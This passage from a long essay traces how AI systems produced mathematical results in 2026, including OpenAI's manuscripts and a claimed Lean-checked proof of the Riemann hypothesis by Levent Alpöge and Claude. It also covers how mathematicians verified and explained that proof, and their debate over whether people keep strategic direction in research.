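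If Buzzard's figure is right, some 400 papers had no Lean code, and a referee who spent a week on each would need almost eight years. OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The three withdrawals in the first day are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because they depend on which papers somebody had examined by then. People also have to check the formal statements in the papers that do have Lean code.

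Outsiders first had to find the results relevant to them. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 of the 372 groups, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marks those with a Lean proof.

### What a list of problems leaves to people

| Task | Navier–Stokes, September | The 722 manuscripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI's staff, after a rumor | People, through a list of about 4,000 |
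| Stating it | Fefferman, in four versions | Mostly the people who posed the problems; perhaps the model for partial results |
| Choosing the route | Agents, with staff moving effort and sharing results | The model |
| Inventing the key ideas | Agents, building on human work | The model, building on human work |
| Searching and carrying out the steps | Agents | The model |
| Checking | Lean for the proof, people for the statement | Lean for about 45 percent of the papers, people for the rest |
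| Explaining | OpenAI's paper, then mathematicians | The manuscripts, then mathematicians |

A list of 4,000 problems reflects a lot of human judgment, because mathematicians decided over many decades that these questions were worth asking. But it gives the model no priorities. The 372 problems with results are the ones on which the model could make progress, which may not be the ones mathematicians most wanted to understand. People can still set priorities afterward by deciding which proofs to read, formalize and build on.

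People who have worked on a problem are often the best readers for a proof of it, but they may have mixed feelings about reading it. Willison (2026) quotes Jake Boggan, who spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture. The conjecture is that if a solid has three edges meeting at every corner and an even number of sides on every face, as a cube does, one can walk along its edges, visit each corner once and return to the start. Boggan found the conjecture listed as problem 180 and wrote that the news "somehow makes me sad in a far-off way".

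OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers. The company also promises better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. For the 722 papers already published, much of the work of improving citations and exposition is left to mathematicians who did not help choose them.

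## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

An AI model and a number theorist worked together for weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas OpenAI mostly prompted its model once for each problem on its list. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had also worked on the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes problems, announced that he and Claude had proved that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line. He released a Lean archive and a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

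### Stepanov's method

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue concerns function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. André Weil had already proved it with advanced geometry, but Stepanov needed little more than polynomials.

A version of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions certain equations can have. One example is y² = x³ + 1, where x and y are remainders on division by 7. When x is 0, 1, 2 or 4, x³ + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, each of which has two square roots. For example, 3² and 4² both leave 2. When x is 3, 5 or 6, the remainder is 0, whose only square root is 0. The equation therefore has 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 solutions, while one might expect about seven, one for each x. If a prime p replaces 7, the Riemann hypothesis for this equation says that the number of solutions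 differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 7, the difference is 4 and the limit is about 5.3.

About half of all x should make x³ + 1 a nonzero square. To show that there can't be many more, Stepanov built a nonzero polynomial that is zero at every such x. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there are at most D such x. This bound is too weak by itself, so Stepanov gave his polynomial a zero of multiplicity m at each such x. Each one then counts m times, but the total is still at most D, so there are at most D/m such x.

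For m up to about √p, he could keep D below mp/2 + Cp, where C is a constant. Dividing by m gives p/2 + Cp/m, and with m close to √p the second term is close to C√p. So for a prime near a million, a multiplicity of about a thousand reduces the error to a few thousand at most if C is small. The same argument bounds the number of x that give non-squares from above. Every other x gives a square or zero, so this bound also gives a lower bound for the number of x that give squares.

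### Why whole numbers have no multiplicity

A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity m at a point if the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero there. For instance, (x − 1)² and its derivative, 2(x − 1), are both zero at x = 1.

Alpöge compared finding multiplicity among the whole numbers to "something like differentiating whole numbers". Whole numbers have no useful derivative. A derivative should obey the product rule, (ab)′ = a′b + ab′. Applying the rule to 1 × 1 gives 1′ = 1′ + 1′, so 1′ must be 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so its derivative must also be 0.

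The substitute was a long chain of theta lifts. An automorphic form is a function with an unusual amount of symmetry, and a theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. Each lift mimics multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. He expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" Stepanov's multiplicity was also about the square root of the size of the problem.

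### From a sum over primes to the critical line

The proof uses the chain to estimate sums such as the total of w(n)(y/n − 1) over all whole numbers n up to y, where w(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The total should be close to y log y − 1.577y. For y = 10, the total is about 9.1 and the prediction is about 7.3. For y equal to a million, the prediction is about 12.2 million, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is less than 50.

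Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this error, and the wave's height grows like yᵃ, where a is the zero's real part. Zeros on the critical line therefore add waves that grow like √y, while a zero with real part 0.9 would add one that grows like y^0.9 and eventually becomes much larger. Because each wave swings both up and down, an upper limit on the error is enough to rule out such a zero.

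A later paper by the company Axiom, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), summarizes how Alpöge and Claude obtained the limit. They used the theta lifts to build a determinant (a number computed from a square table), then found an upper and a lower bound for it. The largest terms in the two bounds are equal and cancel, leaving a one-sided limit on a sum over primes.

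The limit needs to hold only over certain ranges. According to Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof shows that for arbitrarily large values of Y, suitable combinations of such sums have a limit close to √y at every y between Y and Y^(3/2). The wave from any zero to the right of the critical line would break the limit somewhere in a range that long, so there is no such zero. A zero to the left would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none there either.

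Most of the difficulty is in proving the limit, which requires advanced number theory, including methods from the Langlands program, a large network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

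### Six weeks in Alpöge's account

Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. One of them contained a determinant argument that he recognized as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. One starting point for the proof therefore came from a rival company's model. By October 20 he had settled on the weights log p instead of a related function. The timeline ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

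Alpöge chose the goal. As a student he had secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035.

He also says he chose much of the route, combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to the matching situation for whole numbers. The ideas seem to have been the determinant and a new proof of famous theorems by Weil and Pierre Deligne. That proof is based on the signs of two sides of an equation. He had been looking for a determinant made from automorphic forms. Once he and Claude had one that gave a multiplicity of two, they saw that more theta lifts would give a higher multiplicity.

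By then the work had moved into automorphic forms for larger symmetry groups, an area that Alpöge knew less well. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. He cites the length of the chain as one of dozens of striking steps.

Only Alpöge's account supports this description of who did what, whereas Anthropic published long records of the August work on the zeta function. Claude compiled the timeline after searching for when each event happened, and Alpöge warned that some entries paraphrase a summary outside his expertise and might make no sense. He also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. But his account isn't simply an advertisement for himself or Claude, because he claims the early strategy as his own and admits what he doesn't understand.

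It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when Jarred Sumner asked it to earlier in the year. In the fall, it had a number theorist to work with and the new argument from OpenAI's release, and Tao reports that Alpöge used an internal model. Any of these could have made the difference. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but says he can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing.

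### Seventeen million lines

The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, gives their total length as 17,374,215 lines. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments.

Claude also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge looked at its first theorem, where Claude explained that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He called the draft "slop" and did not share it. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading just the Lean code, without trying to understand it, would take one person more than 13 years of eight-hour working days.

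Releasing only code did avoid one problem. With OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, readers had to ask whether the written argument matched the Lean version. Here there was no written argument, so people had to match only the formal statement against ordinary mathematics.

### The checks

Kevin Buzzard posted his four questions about Lean proofs eight days before the announcement, and the Lean community answered all four within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's servers and published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the checks. The table combines the results he reports on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* with those of other volunteers.

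| Check | What it guards against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiling everything | Missing or broken files | All 175,187 files compiled |
| Listing the axioms | A `sorry` or an invented axiom | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Comparing statements with two separate tools | Altered definitions | The theorem is exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis |
| Replaying the files through Lean's kernel | Tactics that skip Lean's usual checks | The kernel accepted every file |
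| Running nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron | A bug in Lean's kernel | All four accepted the proof |
| Building again in a sandbox | Code that interferes with its own checking | The same exported proof |

The fourth check mattered because some of the files use tactics of that kind, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations. This is more than people had counted in the source because Lean generates some declarations automatically.

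On November 22, some of the longest runs were unfinished and Buzzard was still waiting for the official comparison tool. None of the checks rejected the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented many of them, told Scientific American the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, an elementary statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than 1.781 · n · log log n, with the constant rounded. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. The inequality fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,240. Robin's inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so a reader can judge it without trusting Mathlib's definition of that function.

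### The lines that people had to read

Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is short. It places three conditions on a complex number s and draws one conclusion:

| Part | In Lean | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function |
| Condition | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not one of the trivial zeros |
| Condition | `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
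| Conclusion | `s.re = 1 / 2` | The real part of s is ½ |

The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's version has the value −0.977 at 1, a by-product of how Loeffler and Stoll (2025) defined it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

The first version of this statement left out the condition about 1. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if Lean's arbitrary value at 1 had happened to be 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to the primes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent because the value isn't 0. People had therefore examined this statement closely years before anyone had a proof of it, and before its wording could favor a particular attempt.

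The statements about the generalized hypothesis didn't have that history. They came with the release, so people had to read them from scratch. They are about Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. One example, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3.

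The two statements that place zeros on the critical line apply only to zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Another Dirichlet L-function, the sum of 1/nˢ over odd n, equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s). The first factor is 0 when s is about 9.06i, which has real part 0, so a statement that included such zeros would be false.

The condition that the real part lies between 0 and 1 includes every zero the hypothesis is supposed to cover, because all the nontrivial zeros lie in that range. Leaving some of them out would have been the more dangerous mistake. The statements take up about twenty lines in total. They cover the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families that mathematicians sometimes include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

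### A shorter proof and partial explanations

Alpöge predicted that others would greatly simplify the argument, "likely immediately". On November 25, five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines for people to read and a compact one of about 76,000. The compact version passed every check the next day, including a five-hour run with six kernels. The text of the five theorems did not change. The shorter versions use a more recent copy of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that its underlying definitions are equivalent to the older ones.

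Almost all of the original code was therefore unnecessary, but 76,000 lines of Lean still don't explain the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes*. Several people began writing explanations with the help of AI:

- Rubinstein had a 164-page draft by November 21 and a 265-page one a day later, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright. Rubinstein later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.
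- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps it takes on trust.
- Naskręcki's guide links each part of the argument to the Lean code. It marks two deductions that Lean checked separately with the hard estimate as an assumption.

Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are the parts of the proof that nobody had yet written out for human readers. They aren't gaps, because Lean has checked the whole argument. His draft does work through the simplest case in full, so readers can start there.

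Other people could already build on the method. On November 29, Axiom extended it to larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 where a and b are fractions. Lean checked that the extension follows from three published theorems, but the code doesn't prove those theorems.

### Releasing a proof before understanding it

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that Alpöge himself did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed, arguing that Conrad's objection comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that Alpöge wasn't claiming credit in the traditional sense. Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book with the proof off a library shelf, but later accepted a reader's criticism that this made him sound too passive.

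Ellenberg had gone further a year earlier. According to Cutts, he said that an enormous piece of Lean code establishing the hypothesis wouldn't count as a proof for him, because a proof is supposed to help people understand. This disagreement is about what mathematicians want from a proof and doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Conrad's complaint is stronger as a complaint about timing, because Alpöge could have waited for a readable version. Alpöge wrote that he couldn't bear to wait any longer. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and he denied the cynical explanation for the timing.

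Tao expected that digesting the proof would take some time, and he saw an advantage in having "a human author to communicate with". That author had at least planned part of the argument, whereas Sumner had not planned any of the argument for the August result.

### Masullo's 940 pages

Conrad had also spent months checking another attempt at the same problem, a 940-page manuscript on the generalized Riemann hypothesis by his former student Alessandro Masullo. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft online. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI" and "so far looking good", and asked people to check and formalize it. Before releasing it, he had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing.

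About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found using AI models. Such a report is weak evidence by itself. Persiflage, who doubted the manuscript for other reasons, didn't take the AI reports seriously at first sight, because ChatGPT often labels easily fixable errors as serious.

A formal check was more informative. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents formalized the manuscript in Lean and found that 293 of its statements were false as printed. A false statement in a long draft may need only an added condition or a corrected sign, so the count is weak evidence of whether the argument can be saved. The more damaging discovery was that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof implies that this step is true, but Masullo can't use that proof without assuming what he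 set out to show, so the manuscript needs an independent proof of the step.

This group took ten days at most, whereas the twelve referees of the Kepler proof had given up after four years. A person had done all the mathematics in Masullo's manuscript, and machines did much of the refereeing.

### Who did the seven tasks

| Task | In the Riemann proof | Who did it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
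| Choosing the problem | Riemann's question of 1859, which Alpöge took up | Alpöge | His word alone |
| Stating it | Mathlib's definition; new statements for Dirichlet L-functions | People for the first, Alpöge and Claude for the second | Public code for the text; Alpöge's word for their shares |
| Choosing the route | Imitating Stepanov's method for whole numbers, then using theta lifts | Alpöge at first, then both | His word alone |
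| Inventing the key ideas | Combining ideas from the simpler setting; the chain of √X lifts | Alpöge for the first, Claude for the second, building on OpenAI's argument | His word alone for who had which idea |
| Searching and carrying out the steps | Working out the details and writing the Lean code | Mostly Claude | Public code for the result, his word for who did it |
| Checking | Compilers, comparison tools and kernels; reading the statements | Machines for the proof, people for the statements | Public and repeatable |
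| Explaining | A shorter version and several partial accounts | People and AI models, still unfinished | Public drafts |

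## Whether people kept strategic direction

By his own account, Alpöge chose much of the route to the Riemann hypothesis. Three months earlier, Sumner had chosen almost none of the route to the bound on the zeta function's zeros. So the human share of the work has not shrunk steadily. The table below compares all eight cases. "Both" means people and machines each did a substantial part of the task.

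| Case | Choosing the problem | Stating it | Choosing the route | Key ideas | Searching and steps | Checking | Explaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four color theorem, 1976 | People | People | Mostly people | People | Both | Both | People |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998–2017 | People | People | People | People | Both | Both | People |
| Lean projects, 2020–2026 | People | People | People, later both | Mostly people | People, later machines | Both | People |
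| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, 2023–2026 | People | People | Mostly people | Both | Machines | Both | Both |
| AlphaProof Nexus, 2026 | Both | Both | Machines | Machines | Machines | Both | Mostly people |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | Both | Machines | Machines | Machines | Machines | Both | Both |
| Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts, September and October 2026 | People | Mostly people | Mostly machines | Machines | Machines | Both | Both |
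| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | People | Both | Both | Both | Mostly machines | Both | Both |

### What passed to machines, and when

Machines did much of the searching from the start, though in 1976 people still worked through thousands of cases by hand. Since FunSearch in 2023, people have done almost none of the searching when an AI system was looking for something new. Machines took over writing formal proofs a little later, between the volunteer projects in Lean and Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026.

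Machines began supplying key ideas later than they took over other parts of the work, and the change was more abrupt. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new constructions, but contributors to the Equational Theories Project got no new ideas for their hard cases from the language models of 2024 and early 2025. By the summer of 2026, models were inventing the main steps of important proofs.

People and machines have shared the checking in every case, but what people check has changed. In 1976 they read hundreds of pages of casework, while for the Riemann hypothesis they read only a few lines of formal statements. *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the platform Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem, makes this narrower review a rule. People review the goal, the definitions it uses and the main milestones, while agents add other intermediate theorems freely.

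In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) doubts that people are needed even to check whether a formal statement matches the intended one, because he sees no reason why models couldn't do it. He may be right when the intended meaning is in textbooks, as it is for the Riemann hypothesis. But if a mathematician has just made up a definition, a model has to get its purpose from the mathematician or guess it.

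Until recently, people did the explaining, but models now draft much of it, including the long guide to the Riemann proof that Rubinstein wrote with three models.

Of the three strategic tasks, choosing the route has shifted most from people to machines. Until 2026 people made nearly all of these choices, except during the months when Appel and Haken's program surprised them. AlphaProof Nexus and Claude then chose routes themselves, but a person again made some of the choices in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The most likely reason is that Alpöge is a number theorist and Sumner isn't a mathematician. Experts can still steer if they want to, but on some problems the work can now continue without anyone steering it.

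People chose the problem, at least in part, in all eight cases. Machines came closest to making the choice themselves when Gemini picked 500 conjectures from a catalog by criteria that people had set, and when Claude added an easier question to its plan for the Riemann hypothesis. A machine wrote the statement in only one case, the zeta result, where Claude built it from definitions that people had written.

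### Three ways to read the table

People seem to have kept strategic direction in the cases up to 2025. They did not in AlphaProof Nexus or the zeta bound, where people either gave the system no direction or made suggestions that didn't work.

A more modest claim is that people no longer chose the route to a proof but still chose the problem and how to state it. This fits 2026 better than the alternatives, though the Riemann proof is a partial exception because Alpöge also chose some of the route. But choosing a problem now involves less than it did. It used to give people control mainly because they then had to find a way to solve the problem. Hales committed himself to two decades of further decisions when he took up the Kepler conjecture, whereas putting a question on a list of 4,000 commits nobody to anything. Claude had even predicted Sumner's request to push the bound to two thirds.

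The third possibility is that people now mainly judge and explain. This fairly describes many mathematicians outside the AI companies in the fall of 2026, who checked proofs, simplified them and wrote guides. It doesn't describe Alpöge, or the OpenAI staff who moved thousands of agents onto Navier–Stokes. Some of the direction that mathematicians lost went to the people with access to the strongest models. The table doesn't show this because it uses one word for all of them.

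### What clouds the evidence

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that AI companies announce successes much more readily than failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. He points to a better-controlled test called First Proof. For its second round, mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions had never been online. Experts graded the answers of four AI systems built on models that were public in May 2026. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each.

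No company picked those problems after seeing which ones its model could solve. But the contributors already knew that each problem had a solution within reach, which nobody knows about an open problem. That may be part of why the success rate was much higher than the 2.5 percent for AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems or the roughly 9 percent for OpenAI's list.

The charge of selection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the one to watch. Nobody can say that Anthropic found a famous problem that happened to be easy for machines and then called it a milestone. That helps in judging what AI can do, but not how much Alpöge did.

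Almost all the evidence on whether people kept strategic direction comes from the participants. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that Alpöge drove the process. He could be right, but he relies largely on Alpöge's own statement, so his view isn't independent confirmation. Giving the same model the same computing budget and OpenAI's October manuscripts, without Alpöge, would test the claim, but nobody has reported doing so.

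The first column of the table is skewed for a different reason. People posed most of the famous problems long ago, and a result is news when people have been waiting for it. The best-known results will therefore nearly always have "People" under choosing the problem, whatever machines are capable of. If a model posed a good question of its own and answered it, few people would notice. Existing lists of problems also seem to steer the work strongly. Litt reports that three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture, a statement about sums of random quantities, almost simultaneously and in very similar ways, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof.

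Finally, the models learned from what people wrote. Some of their results have what Litt calls a "last mile" flavor, because they finish a problem soon after deep work by others. This is a reason to read "Machines" under key ideas with some care, but it would be odd to give the models no credit, since a mathematician who had combined the same papers to get the zeta bound would have been famous for it.

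### Thurston and the Fields medallists

In the table, the product of the work is a proof. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, rejected that view in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. Collas (2026) quotes his answer, "What we are producing is human understanding", and his comparison of counting theorems to printing the first 10,000 primes.

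In the 1970s Thurston proved one strong theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the area, partly because they expected him to finish it. Having seen this, he put much more effort into passing on his way of thinking when he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, so that others could join in.

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists made a similar case about AI. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight. The proxy worked for a long time because solving a famous problem usually took a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign of one. Others then studied the idea, simplified it and put it into textbooks. An AI system can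 produce the solution without any of this happening, and the medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground.

If they are right, it is little comfort that people still choose the problems. Mathematicians valued a problem like the Riemann hypothesis largely for what they expected to learn while trying to solve it, and people who are given only the answer don't learn those things.

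András Juhász of Oxford replies to arguments of this kind in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. Some evidence supports him. Mathematicians explained the Jacobian counterexample within days of its release and simplified the zeta proof within a month, so people can start from a machine's answer and come to understand it. Both results were short, though, and they arrived one at a time. His reply also does not address the medallists' more practical complaint that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

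### Tao on what happens after a proof

Tao signed the declaration, and his essay, based on a lecture in July, describes in more detail what people should protect. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, but finds it insufficient because someone also has to verify the solutions, explain them clearly, get other mathematicians to absorb and accept them, and eventually work them into the standard theory that students learn. Mathematicians rarely stated these other goals because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the rest.

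AI speeds up the stages of mathematical research by very different amounts. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs to pile up faster than anyone can write them up or referee them. Journals, prizes and hiring are set up for a world where proofs are scarce. He would give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for refereeing and explaining.

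Tao's most original point is that AI systems can write so smoothly that the hard and routine steps of a proof look alike. Such a text may be easy to read but hard to learn from. When a person has struggled with part of a proof, the text usually shows it, through an apology, say, or an unusually careful lemma, so readers can see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao learned to think like Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

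Tao also proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He considers a proof incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even if it passes Lean's checks. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it.

The rule doesn't suit that proof well, because releasing it early helped people understand it. If Alpöge had withheld the code until he was ready to lecture on it, Rubinstein couldn't have started his guide and Axiom couldn't have started extending the method. The rule makes more sense for journals, which take up referees' time, than for a public archive that anyone can ignore.

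A harder objection starts from Tao's own expectation that AI will become much better at exposition. If a model can explain a proof and answer a reader's questions about it, the main stages left to people are acceptance by the community and the slow rewriting of the theory. Acceptance by people requires people by definition, but that doesn't show that their part improves the mathematics. On rewriting, Tao answers that the models learned from theories people spent centuries putting into good order, so the stage that looks least urgent supplied the material for their recent success. It is not known whether machines could now do this rewriting themselves.

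*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites a July blog post in which Timothy Gowers expressed a related fear, that the mathematics would exist but a community of human experts would not. He saw no practical way to slow things down. He imagined that a mathematician might instead choose from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write a book about the selection.

### Etingof and Gerovitch on setting the questions

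Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more optimistic. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they argue that even if human participation in research stops making much difference, society will still need mathematicians to formulate questions and decide which matter most. They add that AI may eventually become better at this too. Their argument still holds in that case because its premise is that mathematics exists to expand human knowledge, and more theorems don't do that by themselves.

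A shorter version of the paper compares mathematicians to a fire department, because a society can't create expertise on the day it needs it and experts lose their skill without practice. The comparison supports keeping people at work on routes and proofs even when machines are faster, since that work teaches them to judge. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that a small research group first brainstorm without AI. The leader would then give the group's notes to a model, and the students would divide up its response and check it.

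They also want to end the "ownership culture", in which a career depends on being first to a theorem, and to value a theorem equally whether or not AI did much of the work. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would instead give no credit for anything a standard AI tool could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. All three would still reward judgment, such as Guo's examples of choosing the problem, reformulating it and creating concepts.

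The best argument against relying on human judgment to set research priorities is an analogy with chess. Teams of a person and a computer showed promise for a while, but *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) notes that computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose when its human partner overruled the program. If machines become better than people at setting priorities, people who insist on setting them may hold mathematics back in the same way.

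A chess team knows what counts as winning, but the computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, that mathematics has no comparable goal. In his view, most theorems have no direct use and matter because people care about them. He accepts that machines may come to propose good questions, but says they can't decide what matters to us, for which people are "the ultimate reference point".

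Critics will say that this changes the standard each time a machine meets it. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, even wants to redefine "mathematician" as someone who strives for human understanding. Braverman accepts the charge. He writes that nobody would accuse appraisers of changing the standard if gold lost value the day someone invented alchemy.

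This is a good defense of people's right to set the direction, but a less convincing forecast that they will, because it is hard to have preferences about mathematics one can't follow. A person who chooses among ten proposals from a model, and can judge them only by the model's summaries, makes the final decision but has little influence. Braverman partly anticipates this when he says that a community can be a credible reference point only if plenty of its members are actively doing the work.

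### De Toffoli and Duede on proofs nobody has read

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a mathematical proof is special because a reader can, in principle, go through it and see that the theorem holds without trusting anyone, while much of what people know depends on trusting others. For this to work, the proof has to be intelligible and people have to be able to share its ideas. Nobody can use 17 million lines of Lean in this way. Tymoczko made a similar objection to the four color proof, but people could at least follow the plan of that proof and see what the computer was for.

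De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians constantly use results from fields they don't know. Almost everyone who used the classification of finite simple groups took it on trust from people who were more likely to make mistakes than Lean's kernel is. So for most theorems a mathematician relies on, it is already other people who have, or could have, the independence that De Toffoli and Duede value.

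Their point about ideas is harder to answer. A specialist who read part of the classification could learn a method and use it elsewhere. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* offered a practical compromise in 2022, before any of this was urgent. It proposed that every formal proof come with a traditional one, so that machines can check the formal proof and people can learn from the traditional one.

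Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, thinks the contrast between formal proof and understanding is false. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that formalizing a piece of mathematics both deepens understanding and produces work whose content is that understanding. Scholze's experience with the Liquid Tensor Experiment supports his view. But Nuccio was describing what people gain by formalizing, and he published the post twelve days before the Riemann proof appeared. It is much less obvious that anyone gains this understanding when Claude writes the code.

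### Machines that pose the questions

All these views leave some work for people, either because machines don't do it yet or because only people could. Some mathematicians expect the first reason to stop holding soon. Litt describes a scenario, which he stresses is not a prediction, in which models take over building theories and making conjectures by about 2029. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) proposes a "Mathematical Universal Machine" that would measure mathematical progress, leaving publications mainly to help people understand.

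Predictions about what machines can't do have often been wrong, which supports their view. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) admits that as recently as January he was telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. Solving a problem also can't be sharply separated from posing one. Anyone who looks for a hard proof has to invent smaller questions along the way, as Claude did when it changed the question about the zeta function. Some of these questions turn out to be more interesting than the original.

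There is much less evidence of AI building theory. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in August that the company's Astra model was not posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches of mathematics. Progress here could be slower because, according to Guo, AI does best when a search has an explicit goal that lets it test and reject candidates. No program can test whether a definition is interesting the way Lean tests whether a proof is correct.

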